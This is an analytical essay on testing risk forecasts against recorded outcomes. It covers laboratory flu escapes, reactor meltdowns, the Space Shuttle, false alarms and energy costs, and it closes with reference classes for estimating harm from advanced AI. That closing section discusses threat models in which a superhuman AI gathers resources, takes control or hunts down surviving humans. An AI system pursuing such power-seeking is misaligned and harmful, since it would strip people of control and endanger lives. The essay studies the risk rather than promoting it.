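In 2014 a dispute over influenza research revived concern about laboratory escapes. Some researchers had altered bird flu viruses so that they spread more easily between mammals, and critics feared that an infected worker could start a pandemic. The US government paused funding for such work that October.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, estimated the risk from counted accidents in the journal *mBio* that December. American laboratories with the second-highest level of containment had reported four infections with dangerous organisms in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby combined this with model-based estimates that an infected worker would have a 5% to 60% chance of starting a widespread outbreak:

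0.2% × 5% = 0.01% and 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%

That is about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year. Since a pandemic might kill many millions of people, they estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year one laboratory did the work.

Ron Fouchier, whose group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had done some of the disputed research, replied in the same journal in 2015. He calculated the risk for his own facility, lowering the figure to account for safeguards such as vaccinated staff and quarantine after an accident. He concluded that his work would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the risk is roughly 3 million to 30 million times higher.

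The counted rate rests on only four infections, so even if the comparison is fair, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5%. The infections also involved bacteria or a fungus rather than influenza, and some of the laboratories may have been less careful than Fouchier's. But these problems could explain a difference of perhaps ten or a hundred times, not millions.

The estimate for the second link also depends heavily on the reference class. In Davis's figures, fewer than one laboratory infection in 200 had spread to outsiders, far below the 5% to 60% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. But most of the infections in Davis's figures came from organisms that do not pass easily between people, while the disputed viruses were dangerous because they might. In 1977, the year of Davis's lecture, a strain of influenza almost identical to one from around 1950 spread across the world.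 Many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

Fouchier was right that a well-run facility should be safer than the average, and a general accident rate cannot show by how much. But reaching one in 33 billion requires multiplying many small factors and assuming that the safeguards will not fail together. For example, a worker who does not notice an exposure will not report it, so neither quarantine nor early treatment will begin. In engineering, calculated accident rates have also often been far below the observed ones.

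Ord and colleagues' correction accounts for the chance that Fouchier's calculation contains a serious mistake. If that chance is only 1 in 1,000, and the risk given a mistake is 1 in 10,000 a year, the low end of the counted estimate, the overall risk is at least 1 in 10 million a year. That is more than 3,000 times what he calculated. No plausible safety record could directly support his lower figure. After 1,000 laboratory-years without an infection, one could say with 95% confidence only that the infection rate was below about 0.3% a year.

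## Reactors, the Space Shuttle and false alarms: forecasts scored against counts

Flight, fission and gene splicing are famous partly because prominent people's forecasts about them failed, so these cases may make a forecasting method look better or worse than it usually is. Long operating records are fairer evidence because they include the years when nothing happened. Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle both have such records, and people had estimated the probability of disaster for each.

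### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Reactor fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops, and it melts if every cooling system fails. In the 1950s and 1960s American officials had almost no accidents to count, so they had to estimate the risk other ways. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes their attempts. A 1957 study polled experts and reported a chance of about one in a million per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. Around 1965 a contractor could conclude from the scarce operating data only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 reactor-years. A second estimate, which mixed diagrams, failure data and judgment, ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. Officials thought these last two estimates were useless and did not publish them.

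In 1972 the government recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a more systematic analysis. His team used event trees, diagrams that start with a failure, such as a burst pipe, and branch according to whether each safety system works. Fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its causes, gave the chance that each system would fail. If a certain pipe leaks once in 100 reactor-years, and the fault tree shows that emergency cooling fails in 1 leak out of 500, this sequence would melt the core once in 50,000 reactor-years. The analyst adds up the frequencies of all such sequences to get the total risk.

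Before doing much of the work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), Rasmussen told officials that a meltdown with serious health effects had a probability of about one in a million. The finished study put the chance of any core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once, rather than from the huge pipe break that regulators had prepared for. The detailed mechanistic argument was therefore more alarming than expert opinion had been.

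The study was also right about an important accident pathway. In March 1979, a small loss of cooling water and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Two months earlier, the NRC had disowned the study's executive summary, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a blog post by the agency's historian. The summary had compared the chance of a deadly nuclear accident with that of a meteor hitting a city. Outside reviewers praised the study's method but objected to "soothing tones" that hid how uncertain the numbers were.

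### Fifteen thousand reactor-years

By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for up to about 15,000 reactor-years. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, count three to five core-damage accidents in that time. The lower figure is for Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, with Fukushima's three reactor meltdowns counted as one accident.

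At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number is 15,000/20,000, or 0.75. If accidents are independent and happen at a steady rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of exactly n accidents when m are expected:

P(n) = e⁻ᵐ × mⁿ / n!

With m at 0.75, the chance is 47% for no accidents, 35% for one and 13% for two, which leaves about 4% for three or more. The table repeats the calculation for other ways of counting. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) also counts three accidents that melted only part of the fuel, two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. The last row uses a count of American reactors from *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report by the US regulator's staff.

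| Record | Accidents | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, Fukushima counted once | 3 in 15,000 reactor-years | 0.75 | 4% |
| World, Fukushima counted as three | 5 in 15,000 | 0.75 | 0.1% |
| World, with partial melts | 8 in 15,247 | 0.76 | about 1 in 700,000 |
| United States only | 1 in 3,840 | 0.19 | 17% |

The 4% figure is the fairest test of the 1975 estimate. The formula assumes independent accidents, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Raju argues for counting them separately because all three reactors contribute to the total of reactor-years. Separate counting is correct for estimating how often a reactor melts, but it overstates the evidence against the 1975 estimate. It is also doubtful that the melting of a single fuel channel, as at Saint-Laurent in 1980, would have counted as a core melt in the 1975 study.

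The rate that best fits three accidents is 1 in 5,000, which makes the record about seven times as probable as a rate of 1 in 20,000 does. That is moderate evidence that the estimate was too low. The study's graphs allowed for its probabilities to be five times too low, which would make the rate 1 in 4,000. At that rate, the chance of three or more accidents is 72%, and the chance of five or more is 32%. The central estimate was probably several times too low, but the stated range was about right. The judgment-based estimates from the 1960s did far worse. Sornette and colleagues count two to four large releases of radioactivity, a rate more than 10,000 times higher than 1 in 100 million.

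### Which reactors count

The study covered only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl had a Soviet design that used graphite. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that people in other countries commonly respond to a nuclear accident by saying "we don't build our reactors that way". Siu and colleagues make a more careful version of this argument. They argue that a worldwide rate treats all reactors as alike and ignores improvements over time, even though current analyses of American plants alone give risks that differ by more than a factor of ten.

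Counting only American reactors removes the conflict with the 1975 study but leaves one accident as evidence. Siu and colleagues' range for the true rate then runs from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250. The reactors at Fukushima were boiling-water reactors, one of the two types the study covered, so design alone cannot justify leaving them out. Their site was different because it faced a large tsunami, but few people outside Japan had cited that as a reason to ignore Japanese reactors before 2011, and excluding each reactor after it melts down guarantees a safe record.

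### Causes that disable everything at once

Tsunamis matter so much because fault trees produce low probabilities by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate systems. Raju recounts that in 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million per year. It reasoned that each of three major subsystems would fail once in 100 years, and multiplied the three probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if no single event, such as a tsunami, can disable all three.

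Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled 12 at once. Analysts knew that failures could share a cause and included terms for this in their models. But Sornette and colleagues write that the standard method considered one reactor at a time and mostly treated the plant as closed off from its surroundings. It therefore dealt poorly with a flood that hit several reactors and their emergency equipment together.

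Estimates for another accident varied even more. General Electric once put the odds that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Wellock reports that experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. A single manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

### Later estimates

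The 1975 estimate gave no figures for core damage from earthquakes, fires and floods. Analyses from the mid-1990s did, and put the total risk at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 100 per year for a fleet of 100 American reactors. By 2016 the typical estimate had fallen back to 1 in 20,000 per reactor, partly because owners had changed their plants and partly because the models had improved. Siu and colleagues call the match with the 1975 figure largely a coincidence. The 2016 figure implies about a 5% chance that some American reactor will suffer core damage within ten years.

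Manufacturers claim much lower risks for new designs. Raju lists estimates from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1.4 million per reactor-year, and shows that the accident record all but rules out such low rates, even if safety has improved steadily. This result is strong for the reactors that produced the record but weaker for new designs, which had hardly run when Raju wrote. Still, the method behind the new figures is an old one that has probably underestimated risk before.

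Researchers disagree about how much reactors have improved. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that operators had learned from accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), which analysed 174 incidents and accidents of all sizes, found that they became much less frequent after Chernobyl. Both may be right, because core melts, unlike small incidents, are too rare to show a change. No power reactor had a core melt in the ten years after Fukushima, roughly 4,000 reactor-years. The chance of that is 34% at Rose and Sweeting's rate and 82% at one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, which favours the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of only 2.4.

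Forecasts of the damage were further off. Sornette and colleagues compared the 1970s calculations with a database of 99 nuclear accidents and incidents, and concluded that events costing over $1 billion were about 100 times more frequent than calculated. That factor is probably too high, because the 1975 study counted only the costs of moving people, cleaning land and protecting food, while the database also includes damage to the plant and lost production. In the database, losses ten times as large are only about five times rarer, so a few accidents account for most of the cost. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the damage in the larger set of 174 events.

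### One in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

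Louis Ullian, the launch range's safety officer, had counted past flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's two boosters. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman set aside the early design errors and took 1 in 50 as reasonable for a mature rocket. He thought NASA might do better than 1 in 100 with special care, but probably couldn't reach 1 in 1,000. Doubling those last two rates for the two boosters gives a chance of booster failure between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50 per Shuttle flight.

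NASA officials replied that the count came from uncrewed rockets, and that the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Engineers do take extra care with crewed flights, which is a causal reason to expect a lower failure rate. That care could perhaps justify a rate several times lower, but hardly one a thousand times lower.

Feynman also estimated the risk from the Shuttle's main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that at least one new kind of fault would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds per flight, so his guess implies a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per flight. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300 and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. The engineers also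 disagreed with each other, by a factor of at least 100.

The managers did use the Shuttle's record, but badly. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights, and officials took the safe return of those flights as a sign that erosion was acceptable. In one case the erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers had not expected any erosion, so its presence was a sign that something was wrong. Counting each flight only as a success discarded that evidence. The record was also too short to rule out a risk of 1 in 100 per flight. Challenger's last flight was the Shuttle's 25th, and at that risk the chance of 24 safe flights before it would still be 79%.

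The Shuttle flew 135 times before NASA retired it in 2011, and two flights ended in the loss of the vehicle and crew. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is 39% at the engineers' estimated risk of 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million at the managers' 1 in 100,000. But the first loss may have influenced the engineers' estimates, because Feynman reported them after it happened, so the 110 later flights are a fairer test. One of those flights ended in disaster. The chance of at least one loss in 110 flights is 67% at the engineers' figure and about 0.1% at the managers'.

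The second loss, Columbia in 2003, happened because foam insulation from the external fuel tank struck and damaged a wing. Feynman's appendix examined the boosters, engines and computers, and noted that nobody had made a similar study of the tank. The engineers' overall figure was still about right, because an overall failure rate can allow for causes nobody has examined, which a sum over known faults leaves out.

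### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Official figures for reactors and the Shuttle were too reassuring. Critics of precaution worry about the opposite mistake, in which regulators act on a danger that turns out not to exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) proposed a general definition of these "false positives" and looked for genuine examples. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013) later appeared in a European Environment Agency collection on early warnings.

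One study examined 88 cases that people had described as false alarms. According to Irish Environment, a case qualified only if regulators had acted as a precaution, the harm had proved absent and the regulation had proved unnecessary. Only four did: the American response to swine flu, the restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. About a third of the 88 cases had scientific evidence of a real risk, and in another third the evidence was still unclear, according to Dialogue Earth. In the rest, the problem lay in how people had defined the risk.

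This is good evidence that people call warnings false too readily. It does not show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner started from lists of alleged false alarms rather than a sample of all warnings. Those lists probably contain many complaints by people who disliked a regulation. If all the undecided cases proved harmless, the share of false alarms would rise from 5% to nearly 40%.

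The definition also leaves out mistaken warnings that officials ignored, because it counts a false alarm only if it led to regulation. A forecaster wants to know how often warnings are wrong, whether or not anyone acts on them. Most of the other cases in the agency's reports have the opposite bias, since they involve officials failing to act on early warnings. Estimating a likelihood ratio for warnings would require a list made when they were issued, including those since forgotten.

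Understanding a mechanism can also end a false alarm, as happened with saccharin. After large doses gave rats bladder tumours, American regulators proposed a ban in 1977. Researchers later traced the tumours to crystals that form in rat urine under conditions that do not occur in people. In 2000 the US government removed saccharin from its list of suspected causes of cancer.

### Ozone and the Kuwait oil fires

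Two warnings about the atmosphere came from similar causal reasoning but had very different outcomes. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they would drift upwards until ultraviolet light split them and released chlorine. Each chlorine atom could then destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because it is free to react again after each cycle.

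There was no record of gases destroying the ozone layer, so a base rate would not have helped. But scientists could test each step of the argument separately. Within a few years they had measured the main reactions in laboratories, and balloon instruments had found CFCs at the heights where Molina and Rowland expected them. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978.

The forecasts of harm were much less reliable. By 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to destroy only 2% to 4% of the ozone layer in the long run. A year later British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station in spring had fallen by more than a third. The models had omitted reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the polar winter. These reactions turn chlorine into a form that destroys ozone when sunlight returns, so the models understated the danger. In 1987 governments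 agreed to cut CFC production worldwide.

In January 1991, as war approached in the Persian Gulf, the astronomer Carl Sagan, the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco and others warned that soot from burning Kuwaiti oil wells could block sunlight over a large part of Asia and harm crops if it reached the upper atmosphere. They compared the possible effects with those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which caused a year without a summer in parts of Europe and North America. Iraqi forces then set fire to more than 600 wells.

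The forecast depended on how high the smoke would rise. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for a year or more. Sagan and Turco thought sunlight might heat the black smoke enough to lift it that high. Research aircraft that flew through the smoke that spring found nearly all of it below the stratosphere. Temperatures near the fires dropped by several degrees, but the climate elsewhere hardly changed, and Sagan later described the forecast as a mistake.

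Nobody had tested how smoke lifts on that scale before the fires, whereas scientists had tested most of the ozone argument before governments took their strictest measures. Tambora was also a poor reference class, because a volcano can blast material directly into the stratosphere. Smoke from large forest fires was a closer match, and it had cooled the ground beneath it without changing a continent's climate.

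General scepticism would not have distinguished the correct warning from the false one. The physicist Fred Singer correctly argued against Sagan on television that rain would soon clear the smoke, but he also wrongly disputed the evidence that CFCs were destroying ozone.

### Experts against trend lines

Forecasts of technology costs are easier to score, because people record prices every year. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made forecasts for six energy technologies from various past starting points and checked them against 2019 costs. They compared experts' estimates with models based on Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. At 20% per doubling, a tenfold increase in production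 (about 3.3 doublings) would cut the cost by a little over half.

The models' middle forecasts were closer to the true costs than the experts' were, and their ranges included the true cost more often. Even so, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030. Every method underestimated how far costs would fall for almost every technology. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) found the same error in wind power. Experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half of what experts had predicted five years earlier.

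Social pressure may explain part of the experts' caution. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they forecast an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar costs had fallen that much in a decade. He also warned that costs might hit a floor. Way and colleagues (2022) used probabilistic forecasts, checked against past data, to estimate that a rapid move away from fossil fuels would probably save trillions of dollars. The trend models behind such estimates have a better record than expert opinion, but nobody can score the new forecasts yet.

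These results favour trend extrapolation, not reference-class forecasting or mechanistic arguments. The models assume that the past rate of change will continue, as CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out. They also need past cost data, which nobody has collected for emerging technologies, so expert judgment is often the only source available. The comparison could not include such technologies, because it needed both past measurements and past expert forecasts.

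## Which reference class fits advanced AI

Energy forecasters had decades of prices for the technologies they were forecasting, but there is no record of superhuman AI, so any base rate for the harm it might do has to come from another reference class. People have used threatening inventions, newly dominant species, known threats to humanity, governments and companies, faulty products, jumps in economic growth, technologies such as electricity, and failed prophecies of doom. The resulting rates for human extinction alone range from almost zero to two thirds.

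### Five classes for extinction

In 2023, Freitas-Groff collected dozens of measures of how often something comparable to superhuman AGI wipes out others or takes over their resources. The table covers the five reference classes that bear on extinction within 50 years. Its last two columns give the two averages compared earlier, of probabilities and of odds, for the estimates within each class.

| Reference class | Main measures | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
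|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Species that died out after humans or invasive mammals arrived | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | Past inventions that looked able to end humanity | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Faulty products | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | Deaths in a database of AI incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks, nuclear war | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

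The case for using species as the reference class is that most arguments about dangerous AI are about intelligence. Many writers argue that almost any capable agent will try to survive and gather resources, because both help with nearly any goal. If so, clever animals should have done the same when they appeared among less clever ones.

AI most obviously belongs to the class of inventions, but as noted earlier, the figures from that class depend largely on the starting prior. Two other arguments support using known threats as the reference class. Someone reading about asteroids, supervolcanoes and AI for the first time would probably group them together, and it is hard for any cause to kill nearly everyone at about the same time. The main objection is that an AI with hostile goals might seek out survivors, which an asteroid cannot do.

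Freitas-Groff trusts the other two classes, faulty products and AI incidents, least. Records of faulty products are plentiful, but the rate depends on what counts as a fault. About 58% of car models have had a recall within 50 years, while the estimated chance of dying from recalled meat is about 2 in 10 billion. The AI incidents involve so few deaths that no statistical curve fits them. The geometric mean of the estimates based on these incidents is higher than the arithmetic mean only because Freitas-Groff replaced estimates of zero before calculating it.

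### How the average changes the answer

Freitas-Groff's priors for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03% to 4%. The first row of the next table uses Freitas-Groff's weights, which are highest for species, then known threats. The other rows weight the included classes equally.

| Classes and weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| All five, Freitas-Groff's weights | 3.8% | 0.03% |
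| All five, equal weights | 2.6% | 0.09% |
| Without newly dominant species | 1.6% | 0.05% |
| Without known extinction threats | 3.2% | 0.34% |

The type of average affects the combined estimate more than the weights do. With Freitas-Groff's weights, the arithmetic mean is more than 100 times the geometric mean. Changing the classes or weights moves the arithmetic mean by a factor of about two, but dropping one class with tiny estimates nearly quadruples the geometric mean.

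The classes are rival accounts of what AI resembles, so averaging their probabilities is the better choice here, and it favours an answer of a few per cent. Even the lowest figure in the table implies an expected toll of roughly 2.6 million deaths in a population of 8 billion. Freitas-Groff therefore concludes that the risk from AI is not a "Pascal's mugging", an argument for acting on a minute chance of an enormous loss.

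### One clever species or 450

The species figure contributes most to the arithmetic mean, and it varies widely with how the class is defined. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived. No other ape is known to have caused such extinctions, so averaging over the eight species of great ape gives about 6%, and averaging over all 450 or so primates gives 0.11%. Freitas-Groff uses all three figures.

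The choice between these reference classes depends on how intelligence leads to extinctions. If extinctions follow from intelligence above some threshold, humans are the only relevant case and the rate is about 50%. If they follow from being somewhat more intelligent than neighbouring species, chimpanzees and gorillas count too, and the rate is much lower.

Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. A forecaster could take this as evidence that a sudden jump in AI ability would be more dangerous than a gradual one. But the comparison covers only a few continents, which also differed in climate and other conditions.

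Freitas-Groff doesn't know whether the species figures are too high or too low. They could be too low because superhuman AI might exceed humans by more than humans exceed other animals. But they could be too high because people may get to design AI, whereas mammoths had no influence over what humans were like.

### Control without extinction

Freitas-Groff separately estimated the share of resources otherwise available to humans that a superhuman AI would control. The estimates ranged from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% and 26%. They are much higher than the extinction figures, partly because history has many examples of a new power taking resources and none of human extinction.

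Some of these examples are governments and companies, which can do things that no individual could. American governments spend an amount equal to about 44% of the country's economic output. Yet these organizations consist of people, and much of what they spend goes back to people. The AI estimates call for the same caution because they measure how much of the future would depend on what AI systems do, which could include futures where humans do well. The 16% is therefore not the probability that humans lose control.

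The calculation is also rough, as Freitas-Groff says. One input, the share of the economy that AI might automate within 50 years, has a stated mean of 30.5%, although every estimate listed for it is above 50%. Correcting that would raise the lower mean.

### Jumps in economic growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used past changes in the speed of economic growth as a reference class. He fitted a model to estimates of world output over two million years. In his preferred version, the hunting economy doubled about every 224,000 years, the farming economy every 909 years, and the industrial economy would eventually double every 6.3 years. Each change made growth more than 100 times faster. After another change of similar size, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks.

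There is a good case for this class because it contains the main changes on record in how fast the whole economy grows. A forecaster who leaves them out is assuming that such changes have stopped. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* makes the more modest point that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another increase.

But the sample is tiny. Hanson had two economic transitions, and got a third by including the earlier growth of animal brains. His three estimates of the next doubling time, 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks, look precise only because they happened to agree.

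Hanson's timing has done badly. If the industrial era had lasted through as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming era did, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996. In his model, the industrial mode would also have overtaken the older one around 2020, when the economy would have grown at the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year. The world economy has recently grown at about 3%. Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a faster mode within a century. The reference class also does not directly measure harm, since a very fast economy could be good or terrible for people.

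### Electricity and the internet

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. A "normal" technology in this sense can still transform the world, as electricity did, but the essay argues that such changes take decades because companies have to turn an invention into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work around them.

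In slides for a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan notes that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker. These figures come from early in the technology's spread, so they are better evidence of a gap between trying a tool and depending on it than of the gap's current size.

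This class comes with a causal argument. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long chain of steps between a new capability and its effects on society, and any step can cause delay. It also rejects the "false comfort of prediction" about particular effects and recommends building the capacity to respond to surprises.

Critics dispute the causal argument. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. Its example is the chatbot Grok, which millions of people went on treating as an oracle after its maker briefly withdrew it for calling itself "MechaHitler". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum post, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

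Electricity is a sensible guide to how long ordinary businesses take to change, but a much weaker guide to catastrophe. This is because a power station has no goals, and because an AI system could do serious damage while only its developer was using it.

### Failed prophecies

The LessWrong user taw proposes beliefs in the coming of a new world as the reference class. This class has many cases, and every prediction of the end of the world has been wrong. Under Laplace's rule, 100 failures would put the chance that the next prediction is right at about 1%. The best defence of this class is that people have not changed, and a vivid argument for doom can still mislead clever people.

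However, survivorship bias affects this record too, and many of the prophets relied on scripture rather than on causes that others could check. The class is more useful for judging arguments than technologies. It is a reason to give less weight to how many people find a case for doom convincing, but tests of the case itself still count.

Predictions that AI itself is about to arrive have a similar history. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson compared the current boom with earlier ones and thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Two decades earlier, he had used growth modes to suggest that the economy might speed up a hundredfold within a century. These predictions show how differently one careful person can forecast after switching reference classes, though they don't strictly conflict, because something other than human-level AI could cause the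 speed-up.

### Weak classes used carefully

Davidson also had only weak reference classes for estimating when AGI will arrive, but used them mainly to set limits. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only annual reports on how much researchers were putting into AI and whether they had built AGI. The main input is the probability this person would have assigned to success in the first year.

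Davidson considered ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build the most informative class. Its 11 examples had a median completion time of 75 years and suggested a first-year chance of AGI between 1 in 300 and 1 in 50. The examples are all successes, so Davidson adjusted the lower figure to account for fields that had failed. Technologies that transformed work and society are rare, which suggested a chance below 1 in 130. If every ambitious field had a high chance of success, the world would see more transformative inventions in a decade than seemed realistic, so Davidson concluded that the chance should be below 1 in 100. Famous mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. This class had the best data, but Davidson trusted it least because proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI.

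Davidson chose a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a best guess of 1 in 300. If each calendar year counts as one try, these values give a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. The estimate also depends on what counts as a try. Counting researchers' time instead of calendar years raises the central estimate from 4% to 8%, and counting computing power raises it to 15%, because both were growing quickly. Davidson's overall estimate of 8% combines these versions.

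A reader of Epoch AI's summary on LessWrong objected that AI research had no clear "first trial", so giving it a probability is meaningless. This is a fair criticism of the model as a description of research. But Davidson tried several starting dates and definitions, and the choice made little difference when the first-year chance was low. He also says that different people would get different results.

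The alternative is often as crude as spreading the probability evenly over decades. In a January 2026 exchange on the EA Forum, *The basic argument for AI safety*, one person wanted to assign at least a 1% chance to superintelligence within five years. A critic replied that each decade should get a very small probability because there are so many decades. How small depends on how many decades one includes. Spreading the probability evenly over 1,000 years gives each decade 1%, while spreading it over a century gives each decade 10%.

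Progress since 2021 exposes a limit of Davidson's method. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the calendar-year version put AGI by 2036 at 4.2% when Davidson wrote. If no one has built AGI by the end of 2026, the same rule gives 2.6%, because six more years have passed without success. In the same period, forecasters who could see the new AI systems became far more confident that AGI was near. *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, from the American think tank FAI, reports that the forecasting site Metaculus forecasts "strong AGI" in 2033, and that some FAI scholars believe systems such as Claude Code already meet looser definitions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

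This doesn't refute Davidson's prior, which deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. To move from his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 to even odds, a forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11.5. Today's systems would be strong enough evidence if, for example, systems this capable existed by 2026 in 60% of the worlds where AGI arrives by 2036 and in about 5% of the others. Starting from Davidson's low estimate of 1%, the ratio would have to be 99. The weak reference classes therefore still affect how much evidence a forecaster should require, but the evidence from current systems now matters more to the forecast.

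### Rules for choosing a class

The members of a useful reference class share with the new case the causes that produce the outcome. Le Conte's limit on the weight of birds failed for aeroplanes because birds lack propellers and petrol engines. By this standard, species are the best class for judging whether AI will cause extinction, because the worry is that a more capable agent will compete for resources. Asteroids and recalled cars are much worse classes. Inventions are in between, since some were very powerful but none had goals.

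A reference class also needs enough cases. The Air Staff based its estimate of 52 casualties per ton of bombs on 16 raids, and the larger sample from Barcelona would have served it better. Species are a poor class by this standard because humans caused nearly all the extinctions, which leaves few independent cases. Product recalls and prophecies both provide plenty of cases. Davidson's use of mathematical conjectures shows that the best data may come from the cases least similar to advanced AI.

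Finally, a forecaster should choose the class before seeing its rate. People who left Soviet reactors out of the record only after Chernobyl were bound to get a reassuring number. Nobody can follow this rule fully for AI, because everyone already knows that mammoths died out and that no invention has ended humanity. Freitas-Groff partly addressed this by publishing every class, including the ones considered uninformative, along with a spreadsheet in which others can change the weights. But one person still drew up the list of threatening inventions, knowing how each had turned out.

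No reference class does well on all three rules for forecasting the harm AI might do. General-purpose technologies do reasonably well for forecasting how fast businesses will adopt it, because there are several of them and the causes of delay, such as retraining staff, are much the same. A forecaster can therefore use electricity to forecast adoption and species to forecast harm without contradiction.

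### Reference-class tennis

Yudkowsky's complaint about "reference class tennis" fits this debate closely. Someone worried about AI can cite the extinction of the mammoths, a sceptic can respond with failed prophecies, and neither has a reason to stop offering comparisons.

Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not decisive. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the spread of their estimates shows which class a person must rely on to reach a given number. Only the megafauna class, without dividing by the other apes, gives an extinction probability near or well above one half. Estimates in single digits or the low teens are compatible with many classes. Someone who says 60% must either defend the megafauna comparison or offer a causal argument strong enough to raise a much lower prior to that level.

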